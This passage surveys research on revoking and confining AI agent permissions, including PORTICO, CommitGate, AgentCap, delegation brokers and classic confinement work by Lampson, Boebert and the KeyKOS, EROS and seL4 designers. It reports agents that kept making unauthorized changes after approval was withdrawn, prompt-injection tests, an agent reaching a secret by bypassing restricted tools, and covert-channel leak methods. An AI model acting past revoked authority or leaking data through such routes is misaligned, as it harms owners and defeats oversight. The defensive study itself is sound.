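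Checking the newest list every time would prevent this, but it would require slow trips between continents, and checks would fail whenever those connections did. Zanzibar instead gives every change a timestamp and guarantees that if one change led to another, the later one has the higher timestamp. When Charlie saves the new text, the document service requests a "zookie", a token that encodes the current time, from Zanzibar and stores it with the text. When Bob tries to read the text, the service sends Zanzibar the zookie, and Zanzibar has to use a list at least that recent, which will include Bob's removal.

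Most documents have not changed in the last few seconds, so a nearby copy is usually recent enough. Requests with zookies more than ten seconds old were about a hundred times as common as requests with newer ones. In a sample week in December 2018, half of the access checks with these older zookies took about 3 milliseconds or less, and 99% took about 20 milliseconds or less.

The zookie protects new text, but Bob may still briefly be able to read the old version from an outdated copy. Zanzibar is stricter about editing and checks each attempt against the latest list. This depends on Google's services sharing one database with consistent timestamps. If three companies run the document store, the mail and the code repository, they have no common order of events, so one may act on the lawyer's change before it learns that the owner removed the agent.

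### Which grants should end with the one withdrawn?

Even when a service learns of a revocation immediately, it needs to know which other grants to cancel. In OAuth, Lodderstedt and colleagues leave much of this to each server's policy. When someone revokes a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also cancel the ones that came from it. If the server can't, those access tokens keep working until they expire. A server that revokes an access token may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent can then use it to get a new access token.

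The revocation request in that standard also comes from the program that holds the token, for example when its user logs out, so it is little help against an agent that won't give up its access. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a request that a security tool can send to cancel all of a user's tokens at once. But if the office agent works under the owner's account, this would also cut off every other program the owner uses with that account.

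Some effects of a token can continue after it is revoked because they no longer depend on it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) gives the examples of using a token to create another token, start a lasting job, or approve the first step of an operation whose second step never checks the token. The office agent might have scheduled an email for the next morning. The paper's protocol lists each such effect as open or unknown until there is evidence that it has ended.

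Cascading revocation can also remove too much access. Suppose the owner gives the office agent access to the summary, and the office agent passes that access on to the helper. In a second case, the owner has also given the helper access directly, for a different task. The same people and programs have access in both cases, but when the owner revokes the office agent's access, the helper should lose access only in the first.

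The rule for both cases is that a program has access exactly when an unbroken chain of grants leads from the owner to it. Checking only whether anyone else still grants the helper access isn't enough. If the office agent and the helper had granted each other access, each grant would seem to justify the other even after the owner had withdrawn access from both.

Systems also differ in how they handle grants made by someone who has since lost access. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules. The cascading rule deletes all such grants. The persistent-edge rule deletes only the revoked grant, and the grants that depended on it stay on record without effect. If the owner gives the office agent access again a week later for a new task, the persistent-edge rule also restores the helper's access, perhaps without the owner noticing. The cascading rule avoids this, but every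 agent has to delegate again after even a brief suspension.

### How much a system has to remember

The two versions of the story show that we can't determine who should have access after the next revocation just from a list of who has access now. Choi and colleagues measured how much information such a list leaves out. They treat two histories as equivalent only if every future sequence of grants, revocations and uses would be valid after both or after neither. Each group of equivalent histories is one "residual state", and a system must distinguish all of these states to always decide correctly.

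Their main theorem is that, with an owner and N other participants (N ≥ 2), at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) different residual states can share one reachability relation, a complete table of who can be reached from whom through grants. This holds under both the cascading and the persistent-edge rule.

The proof starts with a chain in which the owner grants access to participant 1, who grants it to participant 2, and so on up to N. Anyone in the chain can also make a direct grant to someone further along. These shortcuts do not change who can reach whom, because the chain already connects them. Each of the N(N−1)/2 possible shortcuts may be present or absent. Revoking every other grant to a shortcut's recipient reveals whether the shortcut exists, because the recipient keeps access only if it does. Two histories that differ in even one shortcut therefore require different decisions at some point.

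With N = 10 there are 45 possible shortcuts, so at least 2^45 states, about 35 trillion, correspond to one table. A system needs only 45 bits, less than six bytes, to record which state it is in, so storage is not a problem at this size. But none of those bits can be worked out from the table.

Without revocation, the memory needed grows in proportion to the number of participants, N, because the system only has to record whether each one has access yet. Revocation makes it grow in proportion to N². For ten participants and one kind of access, the system needs about 10 bits without revocation and about 100 with it under the persistent-edge rule. For a thousand participants, it needs about a thousand bits without revocation and about a million with it. Allowing each participant only one grantor reduces the requirement to the order of N log N, but then the helper could not hold grants from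 both the owner and the office agent.

Choi and colleagues also calculated how often a system would be wrong if it kept only half of the information about the 45 shortcuts. If each shortcut is equally likely to be present or absent, the system will give the wrong answer about a randomly chosen one at least 11% of the time, however much computing it does.

### Can a model keep track of who has access?

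An LLM agent often works from a summary of earlier events because the full record is long. Choi and colleagues tested this with 16 pairs of invented histories. Both histories in a pair had the same current access and ended with the same revocation and question, but the correct answers were opposite. A model scored only if it answered correctly for both histories. The test used four open-weight models: Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Mistral Small 4.

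When the four models saw only an extract of the events, of at most 256 tokens, three got none of the 16 pairs right and the fourth got two. When they also received a trusted "allow" or "deny" decision for the question, three got all 16 right and the fourth got 15. No model got any pair right when given a dummy decision that carried no information about the grants.

The low scores do not show that the models reasoned badly. In a related test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the extracts for the two histories were identical in all 32 pairs, so no reader could have answered both correctly. GPT-5.6 got 30 pairs right when it had the full history. The high scores with a trusted decision also show little about the models' ability, since they only had to repeat the answer they were given.

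Another experiment is more informative about agents that keep their own notes. Qwen and Gemma read events in eight batches and updated their notes after each, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. They then learned of a new revocation and answered a question about access. The table shows how many of the 96 pairs each model got right from its own notes, from the full history and from an exact record of the grants.

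| Model | Own notes | Full history | Exact record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57 | 90 | 94 |
| Gemma | 61 | 86 | 88 |

The exact record always fitted within the limit, so lack of space did not force these errors. In the cascading cases, Gemma sometimes kept a grant in its notes but dropped the earlier grant it depended on. In the expiry cases, a simple program could answer four test questions correctly from Gemma's notes in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma itself answered only 15 of those 30 pairs correctly.

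These results are a strong reason to keep the record of grants outside the model, in a ledger that ordinary software updates and checks. Even with the exact record, both models made mistakes that a few lines of code would avoid. The tests also did not include prompt injection, which an attacker might use to persuade a model that someone still has access. Dantuluri and Sundi's *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires infrastructure rather than the model to make every authorization decision, because "a hijacked model grants access".

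Choi and colleagues tried such a check with Qwen in two sets of 128 trials. Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in each set. All eight took effect when the system followed Qwen's decisions without a check, and none did when software first checked each action against a trusted ledger. The check did not improve Qwen's judgement. Choi and colleagues did not establish how safe such a check is when its ledger is out of date. If a revocation takes five minutes to reach the ledger, the check will approve the same 600 calls as a 300-second token would.

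## How are an LLM agent's permissions withdrawn while it is working?

Software that checks a ledger before each action can block an action whose permission has been withdrawn, but something has to decide when to withdraw it. The moment is clear if the owner cancels the whole task. More often, an agent needs a file for one step of a long job, and nobody is watching when that step finishes. Coding agents, which write and test software, often get broad access to tools for the entire task. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) named the problem of access that remains usable after the step that justified it has ended, and built PORTICO, a reference monitor that ends such access as soon as the step is over.

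### PORTICO and the timeout task

In the main example, a coding agent has to take an optional timeout setting from one file, `src/api.py`, and pass it through to another, `src/serialization.py`. Before the agent starts, someone writes a task contract, which PORTICO turns into four kinds of rule:

- What the agent may use from the start: the API file, its test file and the command that runs those tests.
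- What it may ask for later: the serialization file and, for reading only, that file's tests.
- Which events end the later access: the tests pass, the subgoal is complete, or that phase of the work ends.
- What it may never do: read the packaging notes, change the project's list of dependencies or contact any outside network address.

The work then goes as follows:

1. The agent tries to read the packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses.
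2. The agent asks for the serialization file. PORTICO finds a rule that covers the request and creates handles for reading and writing the file. Nothing has happened to the file yet.
3. The handles appear among the agent's tools at its next step, and the agent uses them to read and edit the file.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO closes the grant and takes the handles off the list of tools.
5. The agent tries an old handle again, and PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

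A handle is a short reference, such as `g0001:r1`, that PORTICO looks up in its own records. It is valid for one task, one file, one kind of use and one grant period, which Santos-Grueiro calls an epoch. When the epoch closes, the handle permanently stops working. This resembles revocation by version number, except that each grant has its own number, so closing one grant does not affect the others. To use the file again, the agent must obtain a new grant with new handles.

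In PORTICO, the model cannot decide when a grant ends. A passing test can end a grant because PORTICO started the test itself. If the agent writes that the subgoal is complete, PORTICO logs the statement but leaves the grant unchanged. Reopening a closed grant also takes an event from outside the model, such as a person's approval or a new phase of the workflow.

Under similar rules, the office agent could lose access to the confidential contract when the document store confirms that it has saved the summary, or when the owner cancels.

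### The same system without revocation

To isolate the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a copy that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. In ten runs, both systems completed the task and kept the agent within its permitted scope. Each agent then tried to reread a file after the grant should have ended. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts, and the copy permitted all ten.

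In six further cases, a fixed script replayed an old handle to write to a file. PORTICO carried out none of these forbidden writes, while the copy carried out all six. The results were the same when the model Qwen3-Coder 30B acted in six live cases covering file changes, the version-control system git and network connections.

These results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse old access unprompted, because the live cases included a planted instruction to reuse the handle. Santos-Grueiro presents them as targeted checks, not estimates of how often attacks succeed.

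Revocation also kept agents from finishing some tasks. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents under PORTICO finished 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools. In a supplementary test on real software projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task contract and model setup, while a system that never revoked access succeeded in all 42. Some task contracts closed access too early or offered no way to reopen it, and some models did not request access again.

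A stricter version of PORTICO, which could not add to the agent's initial access, finished only 21% of the 185 runs. Most of PORTICO's usefulness therefore comes from granting access during a run, which depends on how well the task contract is written. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately put a wrong file on the list of things the agent could request, PORTICO allowed the violation. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long good task contracts take to write.

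PORTICO both hides closed handles from the agent and refuses attempts to use them, but the hiding may matter less. Santos-Grueiro tested a version that showed the agent a broad menu of possible actions but applied the same checks before carrying them out, and it also prevented every forbidden effect. This version had to block more forbidden proposals than PORTICO in one set of tasks (84 against 67) but fewer in another (39 against 48).

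### Actions approved before access ended

Santos-Grueiro warns that an action may still finish if PORTICO approved it just before the grant closed. The experiments avoided this by handling one request at a time. A system that handles several requests at once must either order the closure before the action or check the handle again immediately before the action takes effect. Murray found the same race in the revocable membrane.

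Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about related faults, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. For example, an OpenClaw user's approval of a script still held after someone rewrote the script. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the agent did.

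Santos-Grueiro then tested whether agents notice when they lose an approval. The instructions allowed each agent to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. Depending on the run, the agent got no signal, got a notice with its next result, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs had the agent complete the task by making an unauthorized change. Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused the rest.

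| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Without a signal, the agents could not see some of these changes, including every withdrawn approval. They also missed many that their ordinary reading tools would have revealed. Of 14 such changes, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead after 8 and Gemma after 13. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol because it used the tool in 34 of 36 runs. Most of the other models rarely used it.

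Notices help, but not when an owner revokes access after the agent has made its last decision. In LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, a person can approve an action that the framework then carries out without checking again. Santos-Grueiro changed the conditions between approval and execution in 23 runs. All 28 writes went through, and the model had no turn in which to stop them.

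The remedy is for the service that makes the change to check the approval in the same indivisible step. The step then fails if the approval has already been revoked, and any change that goes through is one the agent was entitled to make at the time. Santos-Grueiro's CommitGate, which works this way, refused all 28 writes in matching runs.

This is harder when one service holds the approvals and another holds the data, because neither can lock the other's records. In CommitGate, the approval service issues a reservation that allows one exact change, works once and soon expires. If the owner revokes the approval after that, the reservation still works until it expires. In tests across two cloud machines, a lifetime of 300 milliseconds let at least 99.69% of changes go through when they did not compete for the same item. An agent making two calls a second could make about one call in that time.

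An agent can keep working after a change is refused. In another test, agents fixed a bug and prepared to publish the new code, and Santos-Grueiro withdrew, without telling them, their permission to publish it to the live system. When the service did not check for a current approval, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published to the live system in all 12 runs. When the service did check, they never published there, and in 11 of 12 runs they published to a separate test system instead. The instructions named the test system as the fallback, and publishing to it had its own approval.

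A paused action needs as much care as one already under way. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes rules that let a suspended task resume only after a new check against current conditions, even if it passed an earlier one.

### When agents pass work to other agents

The PORTICO experiments involve a single agent. When the office agent hands work to the helper, a monitor also has to check whether the helper's access is still valid.

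*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a signed token for each action an agent proposes. The token names the agent, the session, the action and the resource, and limits how long and how often the agent can use it. In a sample banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. An agent may pass on a token for the same action and resource, but the new token can't allow more time or calls than the agent's own, and it must allow less further delegation. The system checks the whole chain of delegation on every call.

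When the helper uses its token, AgentCap's gateway traces the token back to the original grant. It checks each link's signature, limits and revocation status, and never reuses results from earlier checks. Once a revocation of the office agent's token reaches the gateway, the gateway therefore blocks the helper's next call. Checking a chain three levels deep took about 0.15 milliseconds.

AgentCap can also revoke access automatically. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after a refused request or suspicious result. With the default settings, an agent loses write access after two such events in a row and all access after three. This would contain an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but an attacker could also use it to shut down a useful agent by planting text that provokes three refused requests in a row.

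In nine trials, an agent tried to exceed the access delegated to it or to use it in an unrelated session, and AgentCap rejected every attempt. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran two standard sets of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent:

| Model and test | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.23% | 0% |
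| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 11.95% | 0% |

These figures are better evidence about limiting access than about withdrawing it. Some of the remaining attacks worked just by getting the model to write a certain reply, which no check on tools can stop. Others used details that the policy had left unprotected.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi put a central broker between agents. An agent that delegates work to a helper agent must ask the broker for the helper's token. The broker issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and bound to the helper's identity. It also checks every tool call, and when someone revokes a token, the broker rejects every token derived from it.

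Dantuluri and Sundi attacked the broker in 11 ways, including using a token whose parent they had revoked, and all 11 attacks failed. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised helper could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. The ratio between these figures depends on the size of the simulated environment, which was set at 8,100 actions. The tests did not use a language model. The broker is a demonstration of about 160 lines of code, and its designers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The broker also depends on reliable identities, since an attacker who can pose as the helper can use a token stolen from it.

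Khan and Syed's *Agent-ZTA* restricts agents whose tokens are still valid by separating the most an agent may do under its delegation from what it may do at the moment. In one example, agent A delegates to B, which delegates to C, and C may read and write a resource. A security tool then reports a problem with A. C's token is still valid, but the policy now allows C only to read.

Reports can also affect agents higher up. If C reads a malicious document, the system can restrict C's branch of work and reassess what B does on that branch, without affecting B's other tasks. If a required security report is missing or out of date, the system refuses the action.

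For the office agent, this could mean that the helper loses write access to the summary as soon as a scanner finds an injected instruction in the office agent's mail. Khan and Syed give definitions and worked examples but report no experiments. Their model relies on other tools to detect trouble, and it cannot cancel an action already in progress.

### Every route has to pass through the monitor

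All of these systems assume that an agent can act only through the monitor. Security engineers call this complete mediation, and it is Anderson's second requirement for a reference monitor. It is hard to achieve with LLM agents because they choose their own methods. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) points out that an agent may reach the same goal with different tools, or with the same tools in a different order. An office agent that has lost its tool for reading the contract might instead run a command to open a stored copy.

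Silva, Carvalho and Feitosa, in *Beyond Guardrails*, tested this gap at the Federal University of Amazonas in Brazil. They ran an OpenClaw agent with a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, on a local machine. A file in the agent's project told it to read a secret marker stored outside its workspace and send the marker to a local server. They used three setups:

- A permissive setup gave the agent all its tools.
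- A restricted setup removed several tools from the agent's interface, including those for running programs and using the web.
- A hardened setup changed the system underneath, so that only the administrator account could read the marker and the tested network routes to the server were closed.

In two valid trials of the restricted setup, the agent failed to read the marker through its interface. But when Silva and colleagues acted directly in the environment where the agent ran, they read the marker, reached the server and started new programs in all three attempts. In the hardened setup, all direct attempts to read the marker and reach the server failed.

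The agent's own behavior showed the same gap. It obtained the marker in 6 of 10 runs in the restricted setup, the same as in the permissive one. In the hardened setup, it tried to read the marker in 8 of 10 runs but never succeeded.

None of these 30 runs delivered the marker to the server. In the restricted setup, five runs attempted a network action, and Silva and colleagues could not tell whether a security rule or an ordinary error had stopped those attempts. The exact rates mean little because the runs used one small model, with only ten runs per setup. The direct tests are stronger evidence because they show that the route remained open whether or not the agent found it.

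PORTICO works out which files, network addresses and other effects a command line involves, then checks each one against the current grants. If it cannot classify a command, it refuses it or asks for approval. Its guarantees do not cover commands that reach the computer without going through PORTICO. The hardened setup suggests that the operating system should also refuse whatever the monitor is meant to prevent, as a second layer of defense.

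Many developers have to build this layer themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi found that none of three widely used agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, confines delegated access by default. They ran their test scenario in LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, provides partial protection through OAuth but does not require access to narrow each time it is delegated.

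### What stays in the model's context

Revocation changes what the agent can call but does not erase the model's memory, a limit Santos-Grueiro states directly. At each step, the harness sends the model a list of its current tools along with the running text of the task. When PORTICO withdraws a handle, the next list omits it, but the running text still contains the agent's earlier request, the name of the file and whatever the agent read from it.

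An agent may keep trying tools that no longer work. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents commands with meaningless names and reassigned a quarter of the names between tasks. On average, Qwen 3.6 27B called outdated names 3.67 times per task, compared with 2.33 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the agents kept notes, Qwen's average fell to 2.05, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 2.38 to 2.76.

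Toh and colleagues changed what the names did but revoked no permissions, so these figures are only indirect evidence about revoked tools. Still, they suggest that a system should never give an old handle a new meaning. The agent loses a little time if the monitor refuses an outdated handle, but it may change the wrong file if the handle now points to a different one.

Names left in an agent's context can also help it find another way to reach a resource after its permission is withdrawn. For example, an agent that remembers the path `src/serialization.py` can type it into a command line. Whether this works depends on whether the system checks every access, a property called complete mediation.

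The harness could edit the agent's context to remove what the agent has read, but the agent may already have repeated it in its notes, in the summary or in a message to the helper. The agent can then still send it out through any open sink.

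## Can an untrusted program be kept from leaking the data it is given?

Keeping a secret therefore means controlling where a program can send what it has read. Lampson (1973) named this task confinement in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. In the note, a customer with confidential data uses a service, a program written by someone else. The service's owner, called the supplier, must not learn the data. If the helper that formats the summary in the running example came from an outside firm, the employee would be the customer, the helper the service, and the firm the supplier.

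Lampson assumed that the customer can already stop the service from reading anything it doesn't need. The service can still do the job badly or pass the data to its supplier. The customer has the faulty output as evidence of bad work, but will generally see no sign of a leak.

Lampson wanted a method that would work on any program, including one written to leak. The confined program does not have to run successfully; the system may stop it if it tries to escape confinement.

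### Seven ways to leak

Lampson listed seven leaks, two of which came from A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

| Leak | How the supplier gets the data | Class of channel |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The service keeps the data until the supplier next calls it | Storage |
| Permanent file | The service writes the data into the supplier's directory | Storage |
| Temporary file | The service creates a working file and lets the supplier read it before the job ends | Storage |
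| Message | The service sends the data to one of the supplier's programs | Storage |
| Bill | The service encodes the data in the amount it charges | Legitimate |
| File lock | The service opens and closes files in a pattern that the supplier's program can detect | Storage |
| System load | The service varies how hard it works the machine, and the supplier's program measures the effect | Covert |

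A storage channel uses any operating system state that the service can change and an outside program can read. A legitimate channel is an output the service has good reason to produce, such as the bill. A covert channel is something nobody intended for communication, such as the machine's load. Later writers draw these lines differently. Kemmerer, for instance, counted file locks as covert, according to *The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013).

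The bill can leak data because the supplier has to receive a copy. If the service may charge any whole number of cents from 0 to 1,023, there are 1,024 possible bills, so each one can carry ten bits. That is enough to reveal a settlement figure of up to a million dollars to the nearest thousand. Lampson thought restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero.

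The file-lock leak works on systems that don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. An open file stands for 1 and a closed file for 0, and a program finds out which by trying to open the file itself. With three files, named `data`, `sendclock` and `receiveclock`, the service can send a stream of bits:

1. The service sets `data` to the next bit and then sets `sendclock` to 1.
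2. The supplier's program detects the change, reads `data` and sets `receiveclock` to 1.
3. The service sets `sendclock` back to 0.
4. The supplier's program sets `receiveclock` back to 0, and the service starts on the next bit.

The service never writes anything into a file, so giving it only "read" permission does not prevent the leak.

The service might leak data through the system load by alternating between heavy calculation and heavy disk use while the supplier's program, running on the same machine, measures the machine's performance. Other programs add noise, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get the message through reliably as long as the effect isn't zero, though it may take a long time.

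### Lampson's rules

A confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next, or it could hand over the data when the supplier next calls it. Crowell and colleagues describe a later system, Storage Capsules, that applies the same idea to a whole operating system. Before the user opens confidential files, Storage Capsules saves a snapshot of the machine and cuts off the network. When the user has finished, it restores the snapshot, which erases any data a malicious program has collected, and only then reconnects the network.

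A program without memory cannot leak data if it also calls no other program, because it then has no means of affecting anything outside itself. Lampson called this rule total isolation, and counted any transfer of control that the program causes as a call.

Total isolation is impractical because almost everything a program does on a shared computer involves the operating system. The file-lock leak shows that even a harmless-looking request to open a file would have to be forbidden. The system-load leak shows that the program could not safely use the disk or take turns on the processor either, because the operating system manages both. As Crowell and colleagues observe, a totally isolated program would produce no results and need no processor, storage or network.

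Lampson therefore allowed a confined program to call other programs only if they were confined too, a rule he called transitivity. Otherwise, the confined program could pass the data to an unconfined one, which could leak it. The only exceptions are programs that the customer trusts not to leak data or help others leak it. The operating system has to be one of these, because it can't itself be confined.

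A trustworthy operating system must block every channel, so its designers first have to find them all. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and argued from the listed examples instead. Storage channels are fairly easy to block once found. In the file-lock case, when another program tries to write to the file, the operating system can let the confined program continue with a private copy, so the other program cannot detect that the file was open.

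To prevent leaks through legitimate and covert channels, the caller must determine everything that the confined program puts into them, a rule Lampson called masking. For example, the customer calculates the bill from the supplier's published prices, so the service cannot encode anything in the amount. The service can refuse the job if the amount is wrong. Lampson compared this to the purchase orders that companies send to their suppliers.

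For the system load, the customer would specify how much processor time and disk activity other programs should observe. Because the service could ignore this specification, Lampson's enforcement rule requires the operating system to make the load match it, for example by slowing the service down or adding unnecessary disk reads. Lampson acknowledged that this could take substantial computing resources, and suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead if the customer can accept some leakage.

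### The military rules

The Bell-LaPadula model, which dates from the same year as Lampson's note, addresses leaks through levels of secrecy. Every program has a clearance and every file has a classification, on a scale such as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. The model has two main rules:

- Under the simple security property, or "no read up", a program may read a file only if its clearance is at least as high as the file's classification.
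- Under the *-property (pronounced "star property"), or "no write down", a program may write to a file only if the file's classification is at least as high as the program's clearance.

The *-property is mainly meant to stop Trojan horses, which are programs that leak information while appearing to do something useful, according to Multicians, a website about the early operating system Multics. A malicious service of the kind Lampson described is a Trojan horse. If it runs with secret clearance, it can read the customer's secret file but can't write to any file that an uncleared supplier can read. The rule gives no protection if the supplier also has secret clearance, and it does little against a human spy, who can memorise a secret and type it into an unclassified file.

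In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, Lipner (1975) applied these rules to Lampson's problem. An operating system that enforces the *-property closes the storage channels if its designers have identified everything that can store information.

A small change to the rules can open a new channel. Some systems used a "high water mark", which gives each new file the highest classification of anything its creator has read. Saltzer (1975) pointed out in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* that this fails if uncleared programs can detect that a file exists. A confined program could create 700 files to send the number 700, and an uncleared program could count them without opening any. The *-property appeared to rule out this channel, and Saltzer suggested renaming it the "confinement property".

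Covert channels were harder to close. To hide the load on the machine, Lipner considered giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on the program's own activity. The program could not tell from this clock whether another program had slowed it down, but its user could still time it with a watch. Lipner concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seemed to bring "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", as quoted in Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*. Much of the later work on covert channels has therefore tried to measure and narrow them.

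### Boebert's attack on capability machines

In 1984 Boebert argued that an "unmodified" capability machine, in which only capabilities control which stored data a program can use, cannot enforce the *-property. Others cited this influential argument as proof that capability systems could not confine programs.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro retell it with two programs, Alice at the lower level and Bob at the upper level, and two areas of memory, Low and High. A trusted component gives out capabilities according to the military rules. Alice may read and write Low and may write to High. Bob may read and write High and may read Low. The attack then goes as follows:

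1. Alice writes her capability for writing to Low into Low itself.
2. Bob reads Low and so obtains that capability.
3. Bob reads a secret from High.
4. Bob uses Alice's capability to write the secret into Low, where Alice can read it.

Each step uses only capabilities that the program holds at the time, yet the secret has moved down a level.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro agree that the attack works on the machine Boebert described. But it only works if a program can send a capability anywhere it can send data, and most capability systems prevent this by treating reading data and reading capabilities as separate rights. The trusted component can therefore let Bob read data from Low but not capabilities, and the attack fails at step 2. Such a system is still "unmodified" by Boebert's definition, since capabilities alone control access.

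Miller and Shapiro show that ordinary programs can build the same protection with a data diode, a pair of small objects that share one stored number:

```
value = 0

writer(n):
    if n is not an integer: refuse
    value = n

reader():
    return value
```

The customer gives `writer` to the lower program and `reader` to the upper one. The lower program can send numbers up but not capabilities, because `writer` accepts only integers. The upper program can't send anything down, because `reader` accepts no input. As with the caretaker, an analyst has to read the diode's code to be sure no capability gets through. Miller and Shapiro also quote Boebert's later description of the 1984 paper as "no more than an offhand remark".

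Miller, Yee and Shapiro accept that Boebert's result still holds in systems that can't distinguish the transfer of a capability from the transfer of data, such as those where a capability is just a string of bits. Their example is Amoeba, an operating system whose capabilities work like passwords. Some designers have found ways to avoid the problem in such systems. Bearer tokens are also plain data and have the same weakness.

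### Checking what a program starts with

KeyKOS, an operating system in commercial use from 1983, confined programs by controlling which capabilities they had when they started. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) calls these capabilities keys. KeyKOS stored keys separately from data, so programs couldn't forge keys.

A supplier who wants to sell a program without revealing how it works puts it in a factory, a trusted object that produces running copies. The supplier then seals the factory. From that point, according to Hardy (1986), in *Computer security system*, a patent on the design, the supplier keeps only a key for requesting copies. A customer who wants to run the program safely takes these steps:

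1. The customer gets a key to the supplier's factory and passes it to a factory of their own, which carries out the check.
2. The check looks at the keys that each new copy would start with. Any key that could carry information out counts as a "hole".
3. If there are no holes, the supplier's factory builds a copy in storage that the customer provides, and the customer receives a key to it.

The check does not examine what the program does, so a program written to steal data can pass, but it won't have any way to send the data to the supplier. If the supplier had included a key to its own storage so that the program could save copies of the data there, the check would have found that key.

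Checking a program's starting keys is enough because a program in a capability system can get a new connection only through one it already has. Miller and Shapiro compare a confined program to a pocket calculator from an untrusted manufacturer. The buyer may doubt its arithmetic but can see that it has no wires leading out.

KeyKOS also does not impose Lampson's rule against memory. The customer's copy of the program can keep data between calls because the supplier has no key for calling it.

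A program usually needs to read some shared material, such as fonts or a dictionary. An ordinary read-only key isn't safe for this, because the program might use it to fetch a second key that allows writing. KeyKOS therefore has "sense" keys, which weaken every key that a program fetches through them. The program can then follow a chain of references to any depth but can't change anything.

EROS, a later redesign of KeyKOS, has "weak" capabilities that do the same, as the University of New South Wales' *Advanced Operating Systems* (2002) explains. Shapiro, who led the work on EROS, wrote in a 2005 mailing-list discussion of confinement that weak capabilities refer only to kinds of object that the kernel provides. A supplier therefore can't pass off one of its own programs as a read-only object and have it record whatever the confined program asks for.

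EROS makes the check when a program starts. Shapiro wrote that the command shell always requests it. Because the result also covers a program's parts, most other software doesn't need to repeat the check, and nearly all EROS programs run confined. The result describes only the starting conditions, so if the customer later gives the formatting program a capability to send mail, the program can mail out the summary.

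The method also requires the supplier to give the customer the program. Miller and Shapiro do not claim to confine a service that is already running, because the customer can't tell what other connections it has. The same applies to language models that run on their supplier's servers, even if the user restricts the tools around them.

*Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (Shapiro and Weber, 2000) proved that EROS makes what a reading list at the Cambridge Computer Laboratory calls "a correct test of confinement". The proof covers the method but not the code. Shapiro wrote that a separate project had used model checking to compare the code with the formal model, and that bugs were still possible.

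The proof also leaves out covert channels, since confinement in EROS applies only to overt communication, which uses the operations that the system provides. In the same discussion, Brunswick quotes Shapiro's view that covert channels make absolute confinement of data impossible, but that capabilities can be confined. A program can send the contents of a file through a covert channel one bit at a time, but it can't send a capability that way because the receiver has no operation for turning bits into a capability. The program could still carry out requests for an outsider until somebody shuts it down.

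Bearer tokens lack this protection. A covert channel that carries one bit a second would leak a 256-bit token in less than five minutes.

### The seL4 information-flow proof

Confinement in KeyKOS depended on about 50,000 lines of trusted code, and an error in any of them might have let data leak. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that the seL4 kernel's 8,830 lines of C enforce limits on where information can flow, and a proof assistant checked every step.

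The proof treats the system as a set of partitions, each containing some programs and their memory, and a policy that lists which partitions may send information to which others. The proof assumes that all the programs are malicious, work together, and know all the code in the system. They try to learn the contents of a partition that the policy keeps secret from them.

To define a leak, Murray and colleagues compare two possible states of the same system, *s* and *t*. Suppose the two states are identical in three respects:

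- the contents of a partition *p*;
- the data that the kernel's scheduler uses to decide which partition runs;
- the contents of every partition that the policy allows to influence *p* over the next *n* steps.

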